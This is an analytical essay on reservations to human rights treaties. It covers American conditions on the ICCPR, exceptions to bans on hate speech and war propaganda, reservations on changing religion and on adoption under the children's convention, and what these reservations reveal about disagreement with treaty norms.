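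Henkin blamed "the ghost of Senator Bricker" for the conditions the United States attached in 1992. In the early 1950s John Bricker, a Republican from Ohio, campaigned for a constitutional amendment to stop treaties from changing domestic law by themselves. Many of his supporters feared that human rights treaties would end racial segregation in the South. To help defeat the amendment, the Eisenhower administration promised not to join the human rights covenants, and one version fell one vote short in the Senate in 1954. Henkin argued that the 1992 conditions gave Bricker much of what he had failed to win. Opinio Juris' *The Ghost of Senator Bricker* (2008) quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, who similarly wrote that such conditions leave the treaties "virtually unenforceable".

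Bradley and Goldsmith think the package of conditions was a sensible compromise. For decades the United States had joined none of the main human rights treaties, because isolationists and internationalists could not agree and ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate. The conditions made ratification acceptable to both sides. They also kept decisions about domestic rights with the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, and with the states. Bradley and Goldsmith point out that the Senate has attached conditions since 1795, when it consented to the Jay Treaty with Britain on condition that it exclude an article on trade with the West Indies. They say about fifteen percent of American treaties have carried conditions that needed the other side's agreement.

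The Jay Treaty shows that the Senate can attach conditions to a treaty, but it is a poor guide to whether doing so causes harm. Britain could have refused the Senate's change or asked for something in exchange. When the United States reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed as minors, the other parties to the Covenant lost nothing. The reservation harmed people such as Domingues, who had no say in the agreement.

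The claim that conditions made ratification possible is plausible but hard to test. Carter proposed conditions too, and the Senate still did not vote in the 1970s, so conditions alone were not enough. The committee's unanimous vote in 1992 may mean that the conditions were well judged, or that the Senate would have accepted fewer. Bush dropped the refusal to exempt pregnant women from the death penalty, and he does not seem to have lost any support by doing so.

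A promise to keep to one's present law still rules out weakening its protections, so Henkin's charge that the United States accepted nothing goes too far. Article 11 of the Covenant, for example, bans imprisonment merely for failing to fulfil a contract. The United States accepted this article without conditions, so an American state that brought back prison for unpaid private debts would put the country in breach of international law.

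But the charge is fair for the two reservations that mattered most to the objecting governments. The reservation to Article 6(5) expressly covered future laws, so it left U.S. states free to expand the death penalty for juvenile offenders. The reservation to Article 7 refers to the Constitution, so the American duty changes with how American judges interpret it, much as Tunisia's declaration under CEDAW changes with the Tunisian constitution.

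The defenders have the better case on honesty. A reader can tell from the American text exactly which rule on executions the United States refused in 1992, but cannot tell from Iran's text which rules Iran refused. The United States was not open about the proviso, however, which the Senate kept from the other parties.

### How much of the package is moral disagreement

Three of the fifteen conditions record a disagreement about what is right. The reservation to Article 20 concerns the conflict between free speech and the duty to ban hateful speech. The other two concern young offenders, and both rest on the belief that some people under eighteen deserve to be treated as adults under the law, or even executed.

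The reservation on Article 7 and the declaration on self-execution come mainly from distrust of judges. The United States agreed that cruel punishment is wrong but did not want foreign courts or the Committee to decide what counts as cruel. It also did not want its own judges to draw new rights from the Covenant. But the Article 7 reservation also protected long waits on death row, so the disagreement was not only about who decides.

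Most of the remaining conditions protect existing American constitutional law or criminal procedure. The refusal to give offenders the benefit of a later, lighter penalty is a small choice about fairness, though the administration presented it simply as existing law. The understanding on federalism divides responsibilities among levels of government. Its text denies no right, but its history is less neutral, because states' rights had been the argument for segregation in Bricker's day.

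Federalism also helps explain the reservation on executing juvenile offenders, the clearest moral disagreement in the package. Congress had excluded juveniles from the death penalty for drug-related killings in 1988, four years before ratification, and did so for other federal crimes in 1994. The reservation mostly protected a power that some states wanted and the federal government did not. The public did not necessarily agree with those states. A Gallup poll in May 2002, ten years after ratification and while Texas was still executing juvenile offenders, found that 69% of Americans opposed the death penalty for them.

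## Free-speech reservations to the duty to ban hate speech and war propaganda

According to *Reservations and Declarations*, eleven European governments objected to American conditions on the ICCPR, but none objected to the reservation on free speech. Seven of the eleven had their own statements about the article that reservation covers.

Article 20 is unusual in the ICCPR because it obliges states to restrict a liberty. They must prohibit by law propaganda for war (paragraph 1) and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence (paragraph 2). A speaker who tells a crowd that he despises a minority has advocated hatred, but the duty to prohibit his speech arises only if he also incites his listeners, for instance by urging employers to dismiss its members. Paragraph 1 has no incitement condition and does not specify which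 wars it covers. In 1983 the Human Rights Committee said that it covers propaganda for aggression contrary to the UN Charter, but not advocacy of self-defence.

### Seventeen statements on Article 20

A copy of the United Nations file on the ICCPR, dating from about 2020, contains reservations or declarations on Article 20 by 17 of the 173 parties. All 17 were democracies when they joined, though Thailand has had two military coups since.

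| What the statement does | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the duty to ban war propaganda | Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | 6 |
| Postpones or declines further measures on war propaganda | Ireland, Switzerland | 2 |
| Takes "war" to mean only war that breaks international law | France, Thailand | 2 |
| Accepts no duty to legislate on war propaganda, and reads the whole article in the light of free speech | Belgium, Luxembourg | 2 |
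| Declines new legislation on either subject | Australia, Malta, New Zealand, United Kingdom | 4 |
| Accepts no duty to restrict speech that its constitution and laws protect | United States | 1 |

Ten states limit only the duty to ban war propaganda, and seven also limit the duty to ban hate speech. The Centre for Civil and Political Rights lists the same seventeen states, but its table gives no paragraph number for Norway or Switzerland, so a reader could mistakenly think they limit the hate speech duty too.

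Denmark, Finland and Iceland note that they opposed the ban on war propaganda in the UN General Assembly in 1961, on free-speech grounds. The Netherlands, Norway and Sweden give no reason. Ireland accepts the principle but says it is hard to draft an offence that a court could apply and that respects freedom of expression. France and Thailand read the ban much as the Human Rights Committee does, so their reading probably doesn't reduce their obligations.

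The difficulty Ireland describes is real. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's authorisation, and lawyers still disagree about whether this was legal. Under a strict ban on war propaganda, a Danish newspaper that supported the bombing could have faced prosecution for its view on a disputed point of law.

Reservations do not reliably show which states tolerate war propaganda. Denmark has a reservation to the ban, while Russia has none and its criminal code punishes public calls for aggressive war. Yet Russian state television promoted the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and a Moscow court sentenced the local councillor Alexei Gorinov to seven years in prison for criticising the invasion at a council meeting.

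### Article 4 and the "due regard" clause

Article 4 of the racial discrimination convention requires more than Article 20 of the ICCPR. States must criminalise "all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred", whether or not the speaker incites anyone. They must also punish incitement to racial discrimination and ban organisations that promote it. For example, the wording of Article 4 requires states to criminalise publishing a pamphlet that claims one race is less intelligent than another, even if it doesn't call for any action. Article 20 of the ICCPR probably does not require a ban on such a pamphlet.

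However, states must take these measures with "due regard" to the principles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and to the rights listed in Article 5 of the convention, which include freedom of expression and association. France reads this clause as releasing states from any duty to pass laws incompatible with those freedoms. The convention's expert committee reads it more narrowly, and said in 1993 that banning the spread of racist ideas is compatible with freedom of expression. In 2013 it said that states should use criminal penalties only for serious cases.

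A Danish case shows why the meaning of the "due regard" clause matters. In 1985 the journalist Jens Olaf Jersild broadcast an interview with three young men who made crude racist remarks. Danish courts convicted the men for the remarks and Jersild for helping to spread them. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights held that Jersild's conviction violated his freedom of expression, though it thought the men's remarks were not protected. The Court declined to interpret the clause, which it considered open to more than one reading.

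The United Nations' file on the *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination*, in a copy from about 2021, contains statements on Article 4 from 19 of the 182 parties.

| What the statement does | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Will legislate further only if the government sees a need | Antigua and Barbuda, Bahamas, Barbados, Grenada, Malta, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, Tonga, United Kingdom | 9 |
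| Reads the duty as subject to freedom of expression and association | Austria, Belgium, France, Ireland, Italy, Monaco, Switzerland | 7 |
| Accepts the duty only as far as its constitution allows | Japan, United States | 2 |
| Defers legislation | Australia | 1 |

Britain wrote the formula in the first row in 1966, and most of the other eight states are former British territories that adopted it in full or in a shorter form, so the nineteen judgements are not independent. Tonga copied Britain's complaint about a petition procedure for dependent territories, although Tonga has no such territories.

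The seven states in the second row mostly repeat what the "due regard" clause provides. France later told the UN that it had meant only to record its interpretation, not to limit its obligations. Governments have never settled what the clause means, so it is unclear whether these statements are reservations at all.

Australia said in 1975 that it intended to ask Parliament for legislation "at the first suitable moment". In 1995 Parliament made public racial abuse unlawful under civil law, but the Senate removed the criminal offences from the bill. The 1975 statement was still on file in 2021.

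Thailand withdrew its reservation to Article 4 in 2016, but it still has a general declaration that the convention imposes no obligation beyond Thai law, so the withdrawal appears to have changed little.

The five Nordic states and the Netherlands made no statement on Article 4 of ICERD. They accept a wider duty to punish racist speech than Article 20 of the ICCPR imposes, so their reservations on war propaganda do not come from a general opposition to state limits on speech.

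### The case for and against punishing hatred

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who, at a filmed rally, had talked of taking revenge. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. One justification for this rule is that listeners are responsible for what they decide to do. If there is time between a speech and a crime, other people can answer the speaker, and the police can stop anyone who starts to act.

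The other justification is distrust of government. Officials decide which speech counts as hatred, and they may use a broad law against the groups it was meant to protect. Britain made stirring up racial hatred a crime in 1965, and in 1967 Michael X, a Black activist, became one of the first people to go to prison for it. In the United States, the rule from *Brandenburg*, which freed a Klan leader, later protected the civil rights movement. In 1982 the Supreme Court applied it in favour of Charles Evers, an organiser in Mississippi who had warned that people who broke a boycott of white merchants would have their necks broken.

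Supporters of hate-speech laws reply that the imminence test leaves out much of the harm. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that members of a minority need an assurance that they can live among others as equals, and that public expressions of hatred are meant to take it away. A family that every morning passes posters demanding its expulsion has lost some of that assurance, even if nobody ever attacks it. The burden of answering the posters also falls largely on the people they insult.

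Incitement can also prepare people for violence long before it begins. In Rwanda, the radio station RTLM portrayed Tutsi as enemies for months before the 1994 genocide, and once the killing started, it named people to hunt down. In 2007, the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for Rwanda found that the later broadcasts directly incited genocide, but that the prosecution had not proved this of the earlier ones. An imminence test would similarly have let the state act only when it was almost too late.

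But a legal duty to ban incitement is least useful where the government favours the hatred. Rwanda had joined both treaties in 1975 without a reservation to either article on hate speech, yet the station's founders were close to the ruling party, so the authorities had little wish to enforce a ban.

The argument that officials will abuse these laws is strongest against the bans on war propaganda and on spreading racist ideas, because prosecutors do not have to show that the speaker incited anyone. It is weaker against the ICCPR's provision on hatred, which requires incitement. A person can also distrust officials and still doubt that the law must wait until harm is imminent. European democracies have punished hate speech for decades and kept a free press, despite some bad prosecutions such as Jersild's. This counts against the strongest warnings about abuse, but it does not show that the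 laws have prevented any violence.

### Reserving states that punish hate speech

Most states that limit the duty to ban hate speech have laws against hate speech. New Zealand's reservation to Article 20 cites its legislation on racial hatred, and Britain and Australia say they have legislated "in matters of practical concern". Belgium made incitement to racial hatred a crime in 1981. Malta reserved the right not to legislate for the purposes of Article 20, but criminalised incitement to racial hatred in 2002.

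These governments mainly want to decide for themselves whether their laws go far enough, and do not claim that people should be free to incite hatred. Leaving that decision to them can affect what those laws cover. Article 20 covers religious hatred as well as racial hatred, but stirring up religious hatred did not become an offence in England and Wales until 2007, three decades after Britain ratified the ICCPR. New Zealand's law still does not cover religion. After a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, a royal commission recommended adding it, but the government withdrew its bill in 2023.

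The American reservation is a much clearer dissent, because American law protects a good deal of speech that Article 20 requires states to ban. It also mostly escapes Louis Henkin's charge that the United States refused duties it was free to accept, because the Constitution forbids many hate-speech laws. (The exception is speech that only ordinary statutes protect, which the reservation also covers.)

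The Human Rights Committee was less consistent about these reservations. In its 1994 general comment, it said that a state may not reserve the right to permit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred. A few months later, it found two other American reservations incompatible with the ICCPR but did not include the one on Article 20.

In practice, Japan also limits its duty to ban hate speech. A 2016 national law condemns hate speech against people of foreign origin but sets no penalty, though the city of Kawasaki has been able to impose fines since 2020. Japan accepts Article 4 of the racial discrimination convention only as far as its constitution's guarantees of free expression allow. It has no reservation to Article 20 of the ICCPR, which also requires a legal ban on hate speech, so it has recorded its dissent under only one of the two treaties.

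### Voting on which reservations are acceptable

Most human rights treaties leave open who decides whether a reservation is incompatible with their object and purpose. The racial discrimination convention leaves the decision to the other parties, who have ninety days to object. A reservation counts as incompatible if at least two-thirds of the parties object to it. With 182 parties, this takes 122 objections.

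No reservation has come close to drawing enough objections to defeat it. The most recorded in the United Nations file is fifteen, when more than eighty were needed. They were made after North Yemen joined in 1989 with reservations to the ban on racial discrimination in political participation, marriage, inheritance, and freedom of thought and religion. Canada said that the reservations would allow racial discrimination in these areas. North Yemen gave no reason for them. It may have wanted to protect religious rules on marriage and inheritance, but the convention does not affect such rules unless they discriminate by race. Even so, it is hard to imagine a reservation more at odds with a treaty against racial discrimination.

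The two-thirds rule fails because most governments never respond to a reservation, and their silence counts in the reservation's favour. Saudi Arabia's general reservation in favour of Islamic law drew six objections, and the American reservation on free speech drew none. Finland, one of the six objectors, reminded the other parties of the rule.

The rule was meant to defeat bad reservations, but it has also helped at least one state defend its reservation. In its 2006 judgment in the Congo's case against Rwanda, the International Court of Justice upheld Rwanda's reservation excluding the Court's jurisdiction under the racial discrimination convention, noting that fewer than two-thirds of the parties had objected to it.

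Counting only the governments that respond would not solve the problem. North Yemen's reservations would have failed by fifteen votes to none, but India's would have failed too, by one vote to none. Like many other states, India had required the consent of all sides before a dispute could go to the International Court of Justice, and only Pakistan refused to accept this.

A lower threshold would make reservations easier to strike down, but the result would still depend on which governments took an interest and who their allies were. The existing rule allows a constitutional defence of free speech and an exemption for racial discrimination in marriage alike. If a majority rejected a reservation, that would show that the dissent was unpopular, but not that it was wrong. Denmark, Finland and Iceland, for example, were outvoted on war propaganda in 1961, but they had good reason to worry about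 free speech.

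## Reservations on choosing or leaving a religion

Saudi Arabia lost a similar vote in 1948, on whether people have a right to change their religion. The UN was then drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a statement of principles that imposed no treaty duties. Classical Islamic law forbids Muslims to leave Islam, and most of its jurists prescribed death for men who did. Many Muslims now reject that penalty, often citing the Quran's statement that there is no compulsion in religion, but the penalty remains law in several states.

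The Declaration names the freedom to change religion. Later UN texts on the same right became steadily vaguer about it.

| Year | Text | Freedom named |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Universal Declaration, Article 18 | "to change his religion or belief" |
| 1966 | ICCPR, Article 18 | "to have or to adopt a religion or belief of his choice" |
| 1981 | Declaration on religious intolerance, Article 1 | "to have a religion or whatever belief of his choice" |
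| 1989 | Convention on the Rights of the Child, Article 14 | Only "freedom of thought, conscience and religion" |

### Saudi Arabia's objection and Pakistan's reply

Jamil Baroody, the Saudi delegate, wanted to remove the freedom to change religion from the draft. He argued that missionaries had often prepared the way for foreign political intervention, and he asked whether the colonial powers had consulted the Muslims they ruled.

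The United Nations' *Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Meeting* (1948), a summary record of the committee session on 9 November, contains the replies. France's delegate promised his government would never weaken the attachment of Muslims under its rule to their religion. Britain had consulted its colonies about the draft. Belgium said the UN Charter did not oblige it to consult the peoples it governed. India's delegate thought adopting the Saudi proposal would have been a tragedy, and said India's new constitution would protect the right to convert for its 40 million Muslims as for everyone else.

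The committee rejected the Saudi amendment by 22 votes to 12, with 8 abstentions. It then voted 27 to 5, with 12 abstentions, to keep the words on changing religion. Afghanistan, Iraq, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria voted against keeping them, while Turkey and Lebanon voted in favour. No country had voted against the general freedom of thought, conscience and religion, so the dispute was over what that freedom includes.

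Baroody's question about consultation was fair. Most Muslims in Indonesia and in North and West Africa had no vote at the UN, because European governments that supported the phrase ruled them or claimed to. But this does not show how they would have voted.

Denmark's delegate, Bodil Begtrup, abstained because she thought the phrase would prevent the representatives of some 300 million Muslims from supporting the Declaration. Her prediction was wrong. The United Nations' *Hundred and Eighty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1948) records that the General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 10 December by 48 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. Afghanistan, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria all voted for it, a month after voting against the phrase.

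Saudi Arabia abstained, along with South Africa and six communist states. According to KBIA (2018), a public radio station in Missouri, Saudi Arabia abstained mainly because of the right to change religion. South Africa, which was then introducing apartheid, had quite different reasons, but the vote count does not show the difference.

The Declaration was not a treaty, so a government could not file a reservation to it, but it could state objections and still vote in favor. Egypt's delegate announced "certain reservations" on two articles and then voted for the whole text. He said that people often changed religion under outside influence or for unworthy purposes such as divorce, and he feared that the phrase about changing religion would encourage missionaries. He also defended Egypt's limits on marriage between Muslim women and men of other faiths. He said he could have kept quiet but thought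 it more honest to speak because Egypt intended to apply the Declaration. His speech is therefore more informative than the Saudi abstention, although a list of votes counts Egypt as a supporter.

Pakistan changed its vote and gave a religious argument for doing so. Its foreign minister, Sir Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, told the Assembly that the committee had not understood the full scope of the question. In the United Nations' *Hundred and Eighty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1948), he quoted the Quran as leaving each person to choose whether to believe, and said that it condemned hypocrisy rather than lack of faith. He also argued that because Islam is a missionary religion that tries to persuade people to change their faith, it recognises the same right for other religions. He agreed that some Christian missionaries had pursued political aims or used bad methods, but said Pakistan would accept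 no limitation on the article.

This is a good answer to Baroody. If missionaries bribe or threaten people, a state can forbid bribes and threats without stopping someone who has been neither bribed nor threatened from leaving Islam.

In *A Courageous Muslim Voice*, Amjad Mahmood Khan (2023) credits the speech with saving the article. This is doubtful because the words on changing religion had already passed easily, with Pakistan opposed. The speech matters more as evidence that Muslims disagreed with one another as well as with the West.

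Zafrullah Khan belonged to the Ahmadiyya, a movement that many Muslims consider heretical. When the Saudi delegate brought up Khan's beliefs in a 1960 debate, Pakistan's delegate replied that Khan had spoken for the government, whose position had not changed. Pakistan later changed its position. In 1974 it amended its constitution to declare Ahmadis non-Muslims, and in 2010 it entered a reservation making the ICCPR's article on religion subject to Islamic law, which it withdrew the following year.

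### How the ICCPR came to say "have or adopt"

Because the ICCPR would bind the states that joined it, governments that had tolerated the word "change" in a declaration reconsidered it. In 1952 the UN Commission on Human Rights, which prepared the draft, accepted an Egyptian proposal to protect the freedom "to maintain or to change" one's religion. Egypt's delegate said his country did not discriminate against people who changed religion, but required them first to have three conversations with a minister of the religion they were leaving.

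Saudi Arabia still wanted the phrase removed, and in 1960 Brazil and the Philippines offered a compromise, the freedom to have a religion "of his choice". The United Nations' *Third Committee, 1026th Meeting* (1960) records governments' different readings of it. Afghanistan thought the two sides disagreed only about wording. Venezuela and Australia complained that the new text did not mention changing religion. France asked whether a person could choose only once or could change his mind at any time, and would accept the compromise only if it changed nothing of substance. Ceylon supported the compromise on the understanding that people could renew their choice.

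Britain then suggested adding "or to adopt", and the committee approved the article unanimously. The final wording, in its ordinary sense, covers conversion, because a Muslim who adopts Christianity has changed her religion. The Human Rights Committee confirmed this in 1993, saying that the article includes the right to replace one's religion with another or with atheism. But a government that rejected a right to convert could still vote for the text in 1960 because it no longer contained the word "change".

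Delegates in the same debate disagreed about whether the article protected atheists. France and Ceylon thought it did. Spain's delegate insisted that it did not, and said he would prefer that only delegations sharing his convictions vote with him, because "an apparent but fictitious unanimity could not serve a just cause". Spain and France both supported the result.

The vague wording of Article 18 can hide disagreement about the freedom to leave a religion, as it did in Sudan. Sudan joined the ICCPR in 1986 without a reservation, and in 1991 it adopted a criminal code that made apostasy, the abandonment of Islam, punishable by death. In May 2014 a court in Khartoum sentenced Meriam Ibrahim to death under that code. Her mother had raised her as a Christian, but the court considered her a Muslim because her father was one, and she refused to renounce Christianity. An appeal court freed her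 a month later, and Sudan abolished the offence in 2020. If Article 18 includes the freedom to leave a religion, Sudan's law contradicted it for nearly thirty years without a reservation to record the conflict.

Governments kept arguing about the right to change religion after the ICCPR was finished. When the UN discussed a separate declaration on religious intolerance in 1973, the Byelorussian delegate noted continuing doubts about that right. According to the UN record of that meeting, the Dutch delegate expressed surprise at how completely Saudi Arabia and the communist states agreed. The declaration that the General Assembly adopted in 1981 dropped the ICCPR's words "or to adopt", but added that nothing in it restricts the rights in the Universal Declaration and the covenants.

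### Six statements on Article 18 of the ICCPR

In March 2017, the Centre for Civil and Political Rights listed five states with a reservation or declaration on Article 18. Qatar became the sixth when it joined the treaty in 2018.

| State | Joined | What the statement does |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1981 | Notes that its constitution confines public worship to places of worship and does not recognise seminary studies |
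| Mauritania | 2004 | Applies the article without prejudice to Islamic law |
| Bahrain | 2006 | Reads the article as not affecting the rules of Islamic law |
| Maldives | 2006 | Applies the article without prejudice to its constitution |
| Laos | 2009 | Reads the article as not authorising anyone to pressure people into or out of a religion |
| Qatar | 2018 | Accepts the ban on religious coercion only as far as it does not contravene Islamic law |

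Mexico's statement comes from its history of conflict with the Catholic Church and has nothing to do with conversion. Laos, a communist state with a Buddhist majority, is worried about missionaries, as Baroody was. Its declaration mentions "economic means", such as giving rice only to people who are baptised. Article 18 already forbids coercion, so this part may add little. But Laos also declares that all acts that create division among ethnic groups or religions are incompatible with the article. Officials could use that against a peaceful preacher whose converts quarrel with their neighbours.

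The statements by Mauritania, Bahrain, the Maldives and Qatar are closer to the question debated in 1948, though none of them mentions leaving Islam. The connection is clear in Mauritania, where the penal code makes apostasy a capital crime. In 2014 a court sentenced the blogger Mohamed Cheikh Ould Mkhaitir to death under this law for an article on religion and the treatment of his caste. An appeal court reduced the sentence to two years in 2017.

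The Maldives' reservation refers only to its constitution. Two years after joining the ICCPR, the country adopted a new constitution under which a non-Muslim cannot become a citizen. This widened the reservation without changing its wording, as also happened with Tunisia's declaration under CEDAW.

Bahrain's statement is in effect a reservation, although it uses the verb "interprets". Bahrain sent it to the UN in December 2006, more than two months after joining the treaty, and the Netherlands objected that this was too late. Under the rule on late reservations, one objection should have been enough to defeat the statement, but the UN still lists it.

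Qatar's statement is the most precise. It limits the second paragraph of Article 18, which bans coercion that would impair the freedom to have or adopt a religion, and does not mention the first, which sets out that freedom. The second paragraph is the provision that Qatari law contradicts most directly, because apostasy can in principle carry the death penalty in Qatar, though no one is known to have been executed for it since independence in 1971.

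European governments objected to all four statements, and Australia also objected to the Maldives' statement. Much of what they wrote is the usual complaint about vagueness. Austria made it about the Maldives' reference to its constitution, and Finland made it about Mauritania's reference to religious law. The complaint would apply equally to a reference to a liberal constitution, and it does not address whether a person may leave Islam.

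The Human Rights Committee said in 1994 that a state may not reserve the right to deny freedom of thought, conscience and religion. None of the four governments would describe its own statement as reserving that right. Mauritania, for instance, says that it accepts the freedoms in Article 18 and limits only how it applies them.

### A child's freedom of religion

Article 14 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to respect the child's freedom of thought, conscience and religion and parents' right to guide the child as he or she matures. An earlier draft repeated the ICCPR's words about having or adopting a religion, but the drafters removed them after Muslim states objected.

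States entered reservations despite the vaguer wording. The table also covers Article 20, on children who cannot live with their families, and Article 21, on adoption. Its figures are minimums because Iran, Mauritania and Saudi Arabia have general reservations that may affect the same articles without naming them.

| Article | What the standing statement does | States | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
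| 14 | Excludes the article or subjects it to Islamic or national law | Algeria, Bangladesh, Brunei, Iraq, Jordan, Malaysia, Maldives, Morocco, Oman, Qatar, Somalia, Syria, United Arab Emirates | 13 |
| 14 | Stresses the authority of parents | Holy See, Poland, Singapore | 3 |
| 14 | Reads the article as including a choice of religion | Belgium, Netherlands | 2 |
| 20, 21 | Rejects adoption or subjects it to Islamic or national law | Bangladesh, Brunei, Jordan, Kuwait, Somalia, United Arab Emirates | 6 |
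| 21 | Limits or clarifies rules on foreign adoption or payments | Argentina, Spain, Venezuela | 3 |
| 21 | Protects Indigenous customs of child care | Canada | 1 |

Iraq objects to Article 14 because "allowing a child to change his or her religion" is contrary to Islamic law. The article does not mention changing religion, but Iraq evidently feared that the general freedom of religion includes the freedom to change it. Belgium and the Netherlands declared that it does, and the Netherlands adds that the child must be old or mature enough to choose. The statements these states filed on joining record a dispute that the drafters had left out of the text.

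The reservations by the Holy See, Poland and Singapore concern a different issue, who should decide for a child. A Polish father may think that a ten-year-old should go to church because her parents say so, and also believe that adults are free to leave the Church. The reservations based on Islamic law may reflect both a similar view about children and a belief that nobody should leave Islam at any age, and most of their texts do not separate the two.

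The record on this norm is unreliable, as a comparison with the ICCPR shows. Nine of the thirteen states in the first row have joined the ICCPR, but only the Maldives and Qatar have limited its article on religion. The other seven (Algeria, Bangladesh, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco, Somalia and Syria) accepted without reservation that everyone may adopt a religion of his choice, but limited a weaker promise made to children.

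Concern for parental authority may explain some of this. Timing may explain more, since Iraq, Jordan, Morocco and Syria had all joined the ICCPR by 1979, before reservations in favour of Islamic law became common. Timing doesn't explain Bangladesh's case, since it joined the ICCPR in 2000, ten years after entering a reservation to the children's article.

### Adoption and kafala

In most Western countries, adoption makes a child the legal son or daughter of the new parents. The child usually takes their name, inherits from them and loses the legal tie to the birth parents. Classical Islamic law does not allow this. The Quran tells believers to call adopted children by the names of their own fathers, and jurists concluded that nobody should replace a child's lineage with an invented one.

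Orphans can find a home through kafala, in which a guardian promises to raise, support and educate a child as a parent would. The child keeps the birth family's name and descent and does not automatically inherit from the guardian, though the guardian can usually leave the child up to a third of the estate by will.

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) already allows for states that ban adoption. Article 20 lists "kafalah of Islamic law" beside fostering and adoption as an acceptable form of care, and Article 21 applies only to states that "recognize and/or permit" adoption. Jordan could therefore have accepted both articles in full and kept its ban. Egypt had also reserved them, on the ground that Islamic law does not include adoption, and withdrew its reservation in 2003 without having to introduce adoption.

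The six reservations in the table thus mostly refuse a duty that the convention does not impose. Kuwait's declaration suggests one reason for making them anyway. Kuwait states that it "strictly bans abandoning the Islamic religion" and therefore does not approve of adoption. It seems to worry that a Muslim child could grow up in a non-Muslim family, so its declaration on adoption is partly about apostasy.

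Canada reserved the right to let some Indigenous communities continue placing children with relatives by custom, without the official approval that Article 21 requires. Like the states that practise kafala, Canada was protecting another way of caring for children. But it had better legal grounds for its reservation, because it permits adoption and is therefore bound by Article 21.

The legal question reflects a moral one about whether a child is better off with a complete new family or with an unbroken tie to the old one. Katya Harroudj, a Frenchwoman, had raised an abandoned Algerian girl under kafala since soon after the girl's birth. French courts would not let her adopt the girl, because French law respects a ban on adoption in the child's home country. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that this did not violate Harroudj's right to family life. It noted that the children's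 convention recognises kafala, and that the girl could later become French and then be adopted.

### How the children's convention gained nearly every state

*1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a treaty data page from the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore, lists 196 parties as of 26 March 2026. At least thirteen of them joined with an exception on religion.

Other governments did not always accept such reservations. Sweden objected to Iran's general reservation in September 1995, as recorded in the Tractatenblad, the official Dutch treaty series. It argued that a state may not use its own law as an excuse for failing to carry out a treaty, and that all parties have an interest in the others being willing to change their laws. Iran remained a party to the treaty and did not withdraw its reservation.

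It is hard to know how many states would have stayed out if the convention had prohibited reservations. Saudi Arabia, which made a general reservation, would probably have been one. But the option to make reservations does not by itself explain the high membership, because the ICCPR also allows them, and Brunei, Malaysia, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have still not joined it. Governments probably find it harder to publicly refuse a promise to protect children than a promise of free speech and fair trials.

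The United States is the only UN member that has not joined the children's convention. It signed in 1995, but no president has sent the treaty to the Senate. If the United States did join, it could attach conditions too, as it did with the ICCPR.

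## What the cases share, and how well reservations measure disagreement

At least sixteen of the 196 parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child limit a child's freedom of religion. That is only about 8%, but of the seven norms in the table, only equality in marriage has a higher share of exceptions.

A state counts once for a norm if it has a statement on file that names the article and limits what the article requires, whatever the statement is called. The count excludes statements about courts and supervision, general reservations that name no article, and interpretations that only broaden a norm. The treaty files date from between 2020 and 2026.

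| Norm | States limiting it | Main grounds | Breadth | Objections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on genocide (Genocide Convention, Articles II and IV) | 2 of 154 | Constitutional immunity, a stricter definition | Narrow | 4 to the Philippines, none to the American definition | None |
| Ban on torture and cruel treatment (Convention against Torture, Articles 1 and 16) | At least 2 of 176 | National constitution | Definition only | 3 to the United States | Fiji withdrew in 2020 |
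| Equality in marriage and the family (CEDAW, Article 16) | 25 of 189 | Islamic law, communal law, custom | From one rule on surnames to the whole article | At least 20 to Oman | Several states have withdrawn or narrowed theirs |
| No death penalty for crimes committed under eighteen (ICCPR, Article 6(5)) | 1 of 173 | Existing law | One rule | 11 | Practice ended in 2005, text remains |
| Ban on inciting hatred (ICCPR, Article 20(2)) | 7 of 173 | Free speech, or existing laws are enough | Usually the whole article | None to the United States | Texts remain, but most of the seven punish hate speech |
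| Freedom to have or adopt a religion (ICCPR, Article 18) | 6 of 173 | Islamic law, national constitution | Often open-ended | Mostly European, to four of the six | Pakistan withdrew in 2011, Qatar joined with one in 2018 |
| A child's freedom of religion (Convention on the Rights of the Child, Article 14) | At least 16 of 196 | Islamic law, parental authority | Often the whole article | Several, mostly to general reservations | Indonesia withdrew in 2005 |

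The counting rule matters most for CEDAW. In the United Nations file of March 2026, 25 states limit Article 16 by name. They include South Korea, which refuses only the equal right to choose a family name, and Monaco, whose concern is abortion. Ireland and Switzerland have exceptions on guardianship and matrimonial property, but the remaining text of their reservations doesn't name an article. Morocco protects its marriage law through a declaration on Article 2. Brunei, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Tunisia have general statements that could also affect marriage. Adding these seven states would raise the count to 32.

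### Where exceptions gather

Counting all articles, 38 of CEDAW's 189 parties have a substantive exception. Thirteen states refuse or limit a mother's equal right to pass on her nationality, and ten of them are also among the 25 that limit Article 16 on marriage and family relations. No state names Article 6 on trafficking, Article 10 on education, Article 12 on health care or Article 14 on rural women. Since Kuwait and the Maldives withdrew their reservations, no state names the right to vote. Governments have therefore mostly made exceptions for family matters, and hardly any for education, health care or voting.

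Reservations to the other treaties concern religion, speech and punishment. In each, a government can point to something it wants to protect, such as religious law, a community's autonomy, free expression or the power to punish a 17-year-old murderer as an adult. It is much harder to identify a value that slavery protects, and no state has entered a reservation that names the ban on slavery.

But governments write reservations for publication, so the record contains only the disagreements they are willing to admit. A government that tortures prisoners is unlikely to write that it has a right to. The low figures for genocide and torture may therefore partly reflect shame. Shame is still some evidence that a norm has force, since governments rarely hide conduct they expect others to approve of.

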